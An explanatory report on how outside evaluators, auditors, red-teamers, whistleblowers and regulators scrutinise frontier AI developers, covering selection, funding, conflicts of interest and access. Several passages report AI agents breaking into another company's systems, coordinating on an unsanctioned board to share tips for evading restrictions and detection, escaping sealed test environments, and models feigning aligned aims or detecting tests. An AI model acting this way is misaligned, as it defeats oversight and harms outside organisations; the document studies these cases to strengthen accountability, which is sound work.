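# How whistleblowers, red-teamers and auditors report on frontier AI developers, and how regulatory inspection compares

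## The outsiders who report on AI developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of what the public knows about the safety of these models comes from the developers, who run their own tests and publish their own assessments. Business Standard's *US AI accord*, a news report from autumn 2026, points out that a company can therefore be both the maker of a model and its main examiner. The public learns the rest from evaluators and auditors whom the company lets in, red-teamers who attack its models to find weaknesses, employees who speak out, and government inspectors.

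Outsiders who report on AI developers matter because a developer knows a lot that nobody else does. It holds a model's checkpoints (versions saved during training) and logs of what the model did during training. It uses models inside the company, often before any public release (internal deployment). Its managers know which incidents happened, who decided that a model was safe enough to release, and on what evidence. An outsider with an ordinary account can do little more than question the finished product.

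Outsiders who test only a developer's finished product can miss problems in how its models behave in other setups. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure dropped more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Someone testing ChatGPT from outside would therefore have had little chance of seeing the problem.

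Developers don't disclose every incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that researchers had found an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection.

Some of what a developer knows ought to stay private, including customers' data, legal advice and real trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a worry at both Anthropic and OpenAI that evaluators working inside the company could take proprietary information to rivals. But a trade secret can also be needed to understand a risk. Suppose a model cheats on its tests because of the way the company rewarded it during training. Anyone judging the risk needs to know how the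 rewards worked, and competitors would want to know too. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that overlaps of this kind lead to arguments and to redactions, the removal of passages from a report before publication. Developers hoping for trillion-dollar stock market valuations also have a motive to hide findings that are merely embarrassing. Readers usually can't tell whether a passage was redacted to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

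### Who does the reporting

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. Some evaluators are embedded, meaning their staff work inside the developer's offices or systems for weeks or months. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) was embedded at Anthropic by mid-October 2026, when Reuters reported that its staff had company hardware and office space there. Embedded teams hope to get what is usually called employee-like access, which means access to internal tools, documents and staff on roughly the same terms as an employee doing similar work.

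An auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and gives an opinion. An evaluator can report that a model did something alarming, but an auditor has to conclude whether the company met a requirement written beforehand, and few such requirements exist for frontier AI. News reports often use the two words as synonyms. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a policy paper that proposes a system of these audits, defines them as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Besides released products, the audits would cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, none of which an auditor can judge without non-public information. Outside review so far is more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was checking Anthropic's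 written claims by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August 2026 risk report.

A red-teamer tries to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to report the failure. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has an arrangement with Anthropic that includes such adversarial testing. Others work uninvited on products that anyone can use. It matters a great deal to them whether the developer offers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute people who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

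A whistleblower learns of a danger or breach through work and reports it inside or outside the company. Jacob Coxon did three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reported that several colleagues still at Anthropic backed him, including the safety lead Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon is a borderline case because, in the lines Nolan quoted, he criticises both companies and warns about future systems but identifies no particular breach that an official could investigate.

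An inspector works for a public authority and can use legal powers to obtain evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency, opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers in 2026. A complaint-driven inspection starts when someone reports a suspected danger or breach, and an incident-driven investigation starts when a harmful event becomes known. Scheduled inspections follow a plan or a random draw.

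It helps to ask of each of these people who picked them, how they learn things and who can stop them speaking.

| | Who picked them | How they learn things | Who can stop them speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Usually the developer | Through access that the developer grants | The developer, under the contract |
| Auditor | Usually the developer, unless a law provides otherwise | By checking records and claims against a standard | The developer, under the contract |
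| Red-teamer | The developer, or nobody | By attacking the model or its safeguards | The developer, by contract or by threat of a ban or lawsuit |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | By doing the job | The employer, within limits that the law sets |
| Inspector | A public authority | By asking for evidence and, if need be, compelling it | The authority and the courts, under secrecy rules |

Evaluators and auditors may see a great deal, but only with the developer's permission. Reuters viewed one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Whistleblowers can learn things without the developer's permission, but what they know depends on the work they happened to do. Inspectors can demand documents if a law grants them that power and someone has a reason to open a case.

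A person's job title doesn't determine which row they belong in. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as one of four independent assessors. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. Judged by the three questions, he is probably right, though the work may still be valuable.

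### The five steps of a report

Every report passes through selection, access, finding, publication and response, whoever makes it.

Selection determines who examines the developer and who pays for the work. With a whistleblower, it depends on who happened to be present. Access determines whether the person can examine only the finished model or also its checkpoints, training data and logs, and question the engineers who remember what went wrong.

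Finding means turning what someone saw or heard into a defensible claim. It is limited by the scope of the assessment and by the proof required. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could accelerate AI research and development, and its summary explicitly excludes whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals. If an engineer tells an evaluator something in conversation, the evaluator may need an attestation, a formal statement in which the developer confirms it, before treating it as a publishable fact. Mowshowitz quotes such terms from the agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, another of the four assessors.

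Publication determines how much of the finding reaches the public and who words it. Response is what the developer or an authority then does about the finding, such as delaying a model, repairing a safeguard, opening an investigation or doing nothing.

Information lost at one step is also missing from all the later ones. An evaluator who never saw a training run can't report on it, even if the publication terms are generous. Early losses are also harder to notice. Evaluators can see a redaction and may be able to object to it in public, but they can't object to the omission of a record they never suspected existed.

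### How the question became urgent in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had likely carried it out until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

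The scale became clear after METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Press accounts, including Tom's Guide's, generally describe an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. METR interpreted it slightly differently, saying the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked more than to get a copy of the answers.

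Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and the economic damage was small, but it was not the only such incident. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had got into the real systems of outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

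Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the incident in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worried that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) within 6 to 12 months. He proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up, and thought a promise to slow down would be worth little unless outsiders could verify it.

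He therefore proposed that each frontier developer commit to "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". These teams would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents" and help judge the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. (Alignment means, roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.) "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he added. Reuters quoted a promise that evaluators could release their key findings "without editorial control". Nolan reported that the arrangement would be permanent and would give evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

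Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. Both work alongside the staff of the company they examine, but the comparison is weaker on accountability, since a bank supervisor reports to a regulator and Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he said, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information, though what counts as sensitive is open to dispute.

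The third promise came on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside check, and a board committee to oversee the other three. For the outside check, each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

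This is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised two weeks earlier. The clause contains nothing about employee-like access or publication, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Business Standard noted that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord is also not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

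In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for American legislation based on five principles, one of which was embedded evaluators, and said that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which in his view the agreements do not meet. In early December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he welcomed the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI were letting evaluators in, but judged that neither was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

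## Who chooses the evaluators and auditors, and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the evaluators who now work inside them. Reuters reported that this worries outside experts. The concern is that a company can choose lenient evaluators, and that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on it.

### Whom the developers chose

Anthropic began its embedded evaluator partnerships in September 2026 with Accenture's Faculty. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can do similar work for other developers. METR and SecureBio followed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by mid-October Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face. METR has six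 people at Anthropic with employee-like access, while the other partnerships are at an earlier stage and give the evaluators less access.

Anthropic has said it looks for four things in an evaluator, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report. One is expertise, which includes understanding how an evaluation can go wrong, for example because a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Another is independence, meaning the evaluator holds no shares in Anthropic and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. The other two are access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

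OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a different job. Apollo is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR is looking at misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after the main phase of training, and Goodfire is analysing models while they train.

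All four are respectable choices, and even Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI has broken its promise on access, calls them good picks. The objection is that OpenAI keeps the power to choose. If an organisation writes a harsh report this winter, OpenAI can choose a different one for the next assessment without explaining why.

A developer that chooses its evaluator also largely chooses what is evaluated. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying for OpenAI, but the first phase covers only that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for such an assessment.

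### How developers vet individual staff

A developer can also have a say in which of the evaluator's employees take part. Transluce set out the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026. OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

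These grounds for turning staff away are reasonable, because the staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and a company should be able to reject someone who is about to join a competitor. But OpenAI decides whether the grounds apply, so it could reject a researcher known for harsh criticism on confidentiality grounds, and nobody outside could check its reasons. Transluce has promised to report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined, but its post doesn't promise to report on staff whom OpenAI turns down. It could easily do so by giving the number without naming anybody.

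Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can approve individual team members in many of the assessments, and can choose which of its own employees some assessors speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

Developers also worry about where evaluators work next. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in October would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a rule would matter a lot to it. Clubic reports that METR researchers outside the team embedded at Anthropic already can't see that team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

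Separating teams in this way protects trade secrets but ties up staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are more than a tenth of the organisation. If each developer insists on a separate team, a small evaluator will soon run out of people.

### Rules on equity, conflicts and cooling-off periods

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, is the closest thing to a shared rulebook. It requires that the developer being assessed has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes. Transluce says it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

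Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He points out that its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, just finished a consulting job there, or has a job offer from the company can truthfully answer no.

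Bak-Coleman cites two real cases. An evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist didn't mention the recent job. For the first case, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told its readers about the job talks. That is to METR's credit, but the checklist question was too narrow to catch them.

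Other fields consider past competing interests as well as current ones. The journal *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. American heart associations go further for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

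AEF-1 is weaker on control by competitors. Bak-Coleman reads its rule on control as covering only the developer under assessment, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity the rival held. He gives the example of Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor may have none. Still, a reader of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know whether Anthropic still owns a stake.

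A cooling-off period is the time someone must wait before moving between a company and the body that examines it. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 has none in either direction. Finance has one that would be easy to copy. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers has just come from the firm's audit team.

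A four-year ban of that kind on former employees would leave evaluators with fewer people able to spot a misleading answer, because many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained learned it at a frontier developer, often recently. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that such people often still hold equity they can't yet sell. Four years of mandatory disclosure would exclude nobody and would close most of the gap that Bak-Coleman describes. A ban makes more sense for people who are negotiating a job with the company under assessment, because the evaluator can put somebody else on the team.

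### Who pays

Developers don't pay for all of this work. METR says it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Tom's Guide reported that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. Transluce and its staff aren't accepting payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and lends them devices and desks.

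METR is funded by donors. CNBC (2026) reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. That is a lot for an organisation of its size, and METR could lose a developer's goodwill without having to lay anyone off.

But donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and he describes the Forum's members as tied to the industry through billionaires and their foundations. A donor with AI shares might prefer mild reports, while one who gives out of fear of AI might prefer alarming ones. If an evaluator lists its large donors and any major AI holdings it knows they have, readers can take these possible biases into account.

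Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its contribution, and gave the "importance and urgency" of the work as its reason. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide.

The joint business probably matters more than the fee. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments use AI. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe in some important way, it could put off customers to whom another part of Accenture hopes to sell Claude projects. But Accenture is huge and has many other clients, so it can better afford to lose Anthropic's business than a start-up with one big customer could. Whether Faculty's staff feel free to risk that loss depends on how Accenture judges and rewards them, which neither company has explained.

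Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is closer to an engineering supplier. A supplier can do a lot for safety, but it has less reason to embarrass its client in public. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. That suggests Goodfire isn't desperate for OpenAI's money. It also shows how easily a developer could come to own its assessor.

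### The open letter on commercial ties

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter setting out the evaluators' own terms. It had more than 100 signatories at publication and more than 200 by the following month. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, all of whom signed in a personal capacity.

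The letter's first condition is that frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. The evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers and should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. The letter also calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence that their money will continue after an unflattering report, and for each developer to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

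These conditions allow an ordinary fee as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is very hard to reconcile with them, because the group exists to do business with Anthropic's products. The letter doesn't define "significant", so Accenture could argue that Anthropic accounts for a small share of its revenue, but a rule that allowed the joint group would exclude almost nothing.

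Some of the signatories stand to gain from the rule, since it favours specialist nonprofits over consulting firms. Their argument therefore needs careful examination, but I think it holds up, because accountants reached a similar conclusion after bad experience. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

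CNBC reported that Anthropic acknowledged there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical".

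None of these statements justifies combining an evaluation contract with a joint business. When Reuters questioned the developers in October, they discussed control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's later requirement that evaluators be free of financial dependence comes closest to addressing the issue, but it raises the question of whether Anthropic's first choice meets that requirement.

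### When it pays to shade a report

An evaluator shades a report by making it milder than the evidence warrants, for example by calling a serious fault moderate or leaving out a doubtful case that would count against the developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC about the temptation to do this, saying that after an unfavourable report an auditor asks, "Is my business going to dry up?"

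A short formula captures the incentive. Shading pays when

**r × V > q × L**

The left side is the expected loss from reporting honestly, where r is the added chance of losing future work after an adverse report and V is the value of that work. The right side is the expected loss from shading the report, where q is the chance that a re-check exposes the shading and L is the loss that follows, such as a ruined reputation or a cancelled licence.

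Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of losing its next contract if it writes a mild report and a 60% chance if it writes a harsh one. Then r is 40 percentage points. If future work is worth $5 million, honesty costs the evaluator an expected $2 million. If a re-check would expose shading 5% of the time, and exposure would cost $10 million, shading costs an expected $0.5 million, so a purely self-interested evaluator would shade its report. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

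| Invented case | r | V | r × V | q | L | q × L | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, few re-checks | 40% | $5m | $2m | 5% | $10m | $0.5m | Yes |
| Developer chooses, frequent re-checks | 40% | $5m | $2m | 25% | $10m | $2.5m | No |
| Someone else chooses, few re-checks | 5% | $5m | $0.25m | 5% | $10m | $0.5m | No |
| Developer chooses, large joint business, frequent re-checks | 40% | $50m | $20m | 25% | $10m | $2.5m | Yes |

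In the first case, honesty is the better bet only if re-checks expose shading more than 20% of the time, because $2 million is 20% of $10 million. In the last case, other commercial business raises V, so a rate of re-checking that would keep a small evaluator honest is far too low.

Refusing payment lowers V but doesn't bring it to zero, because an unpaid evaluator still wants access, without which there is nothing to evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know "it comes at a cost". There is some direct evidence from METR and Redwood Research, which stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR took no fee for that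 work.

The risk of losing its reputation gives an evaluator some reason to be honest, especially if it is a nonprofit whose donors pay for independence. But a large L, the loss if it is caught, doesn't help much if the people doing the work believe that q, the chance of being caught, is close to zero. Arthur Andersen had a great reputation, and the firm collapsed after losing it. A partner who wants to keep a client may also think more about this year's fees than about the firm's survival.

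The formula leaves out conscience, and many people in this field took their jobs because AI worries them. It also leaves out the fact that honest evaluators differ in how much evidence they want before they call something dangerous. A developer that can choose among them will tend to prefer those who want more evidence, and it will get milder reports even if nobody slants their findings. Re-checks for dishonesty won't catch this, so fixing it requires someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator.

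### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported the readings to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

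The economists ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't shop around.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool, so no factory could withhold it.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
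- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when compared with the repeat measurements.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit, whatever the chimney actually emitted. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported that about 7% of factories were over the limit, when the true share was about 59%.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system (a standard deviation measures how much emissions typically vary between factories), and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors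 with honest ones.

In the formula, random assignment and central payment reduced r to almost zero, and repeat measurements raised q. But the experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how well random assignment would work without repeat measurements, or how well repeat measurements would work without random assignment.

The basic lesson about incentives probably carries over well to frontier AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to industrial pollution. The practical arrangements are harder to copy, partly because there are so few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had many auditing firms that could do much the same job. Apollo, METR, Transluce and SecureBio have different specialities, so it would make no sense for a lottery to send a biosecurity group to examine reinforcement learning. With only two or three qualified candidates for each subject, a random draw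 would also change little, since a developer would soon meet the same evaluators again.

The number of evaluators is growing. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. However, even well-funded companies need time to develop experienced evaluators, and new ones may well recruit from METR and Apollo instead of adding to the total.

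AI evaluations are also harder to re-check. An inspector can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the two readings with a legal limit, but AI evaluations rarely have a single number or a limit. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that each step from a single model to a system, and then to many agents working together, adds more sources of variation. If a second evaluator gets a different answer, the first may have slanted its report, or the two may have run different tests.

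The factories in Gujarat cut emissions at least partly because truthful readings would reach a regulator that could punish them. A truthful report on an AI developer may reach only the public and the company's board.

Even so, developers and evaluators could borrow several parts of the experiment now. Developers could pay into a common pool and let someone else distribute the money, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend and as Anthropic says it wants eventually. Industry has a precedent for doing this itself. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded a shared inspection association, which became the first of the TÜV bodies that now test cars and medical devices.

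A second evaluator could also re-check a random sample of the first one's work, for example by regrading the same transcripts of a model's behaviour. This avoids much of Reuel's problem, because both evaluators would be judging the same evidence. Where two or three organisations are qualified, an outside body could choose between them, and the developer could object only on grounds of security or conflict of interest. A developer would lose little from these changes unless it was relying on its power to choose the evaluator.

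### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly been slower to require outside assessment than developers have been to promise it. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

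The most developed requirement is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

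Signatories must have independent external evaluators test such a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe. It can also skip it if it looked early enough for qualified evaluators and found none. One search method the Code suggests is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

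The developer picks the evaluator. Evaluators must be independent, have expertise in the risk in question and experience of testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must explain its choice, or justify using no external evaluator, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The report to the AI Office must include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

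The EU now expects outside evaluation as part of releasing a very capable model, but it has done little about the incentive problem. The developer still chooses the evaluator and may pay it. Having to explain the choice helps a bit, because an official can ask why a developer keeps choosing the same friendly firm. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply.

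**California.** In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that build on a proposal by Fathom, a policy nonprofit, that governments license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. SB 813 sets up a state framework for these groups, called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, according to CNBC. By default, California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027.

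These laws deal mainly with who is qualified to do the checking. Licensing verifiers doesn't in itself oblige a developer to hire one, and the idea began as a voluntary scheme. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from a private body approved by the state's attorney general and gain a defence against some lawsuits in return. Legislators reworked the bill before it passed, so the signed law may not contain that defence. The registry in AB 1405 lets customers and officials see who is in the business of auditing AI, but it can't by itself show that an auditor is any good or stop a developer from picking the most lenient one listed.

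Compulsory audits, the subject of Illinois SB 315, improve on a voluntary system because a developer can't avoid scrutiny by declining to invite an auditor. But if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat, the auditor still has an incentive to report favorably. The rules on appointment and payment therefore matter at least as much as the duty to be audited.

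Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in July 2026. Independent verification organisations are a key part of it, and Fathom helped draft the language. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said he had told one of the sponsors that OpenAI supported the provision on these organisations. The Act was still a bill when CNBC described it in October, and Amodei was still calling for federal legislation in November. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards similar systems.

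Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing verifiers addresses part of this problem. A verifier has more to lose from a dishonest report if its licence could be revoked, which raises L, and a regulator that inspects verifiers' work raises q.

Fathom calls its proposal a marketplace, however, which implies that developers would choose their own verifiers. They could still choose whichever licensed verifier was least demanding. A legislature could prevent this by having the licensing authority assign the verifier and collect the fee, which would be close to the system that worked in Gujarat.

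## What evaluators are allowed to see

Even evaluators chosen and paid by someone other than the developer usually depend on the developer for access. That access ranges from querying the public product to reading internal records and talking to the engineers who were there when something went wrong.

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model inputs and read the outputs, but can't look inside the model or learn how the company made it. Casper and colleagues argued early on, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), that auditors also need to examine a model's internals, along with code, data and documents from its development. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar case for general-purpose models, partly because a model's internals can reveal risks that don't show up in its answers.

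### The ladder of access

Access works like a ladder. Each rung lets an evaluator check a claim that it previously had to take on trust.

Evaluators with the least access can use only the finished model. With an ordinary account, they can test the claim that the model refuses to help someone build a weapon, which they couldn't do by reading the company's documents. One answer that helps is enough to disprove the claim, but no number of refusals can prove it, because there is always another way to ask.

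The next level up gives evaluators access to the model's reasoning and internals. Many models write out a chain of thought as they work through a problem, and a few evaluators can read this text raw. Some can also study the numbers inside the model as it runs. This access lets an evaluator start to check whether a model that passed up a chance to cheat did so for the right reason. A model that has spotted a test may give the same answer as one that would never cheat. Its chain of thought may reveal that it spotted the test, although this text isn't a perfect record of what drives the model.

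Checkpoints let an evaluator run the same test on versions of a model from the start, middle and end of training. If a developer claims that its model never went through a phase of sabotaging its tasks, examining the finished model can't settle the claim, because later training may have changed the behaviour.

Training and monitoring records let an evaluator check claims about what has already happened, such as that no model tried to get around the company's safeguards during internal use, whereas new experiments can show only what a model might do. Records also let an evaluator disagree with the company about what its evidence means, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall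 risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

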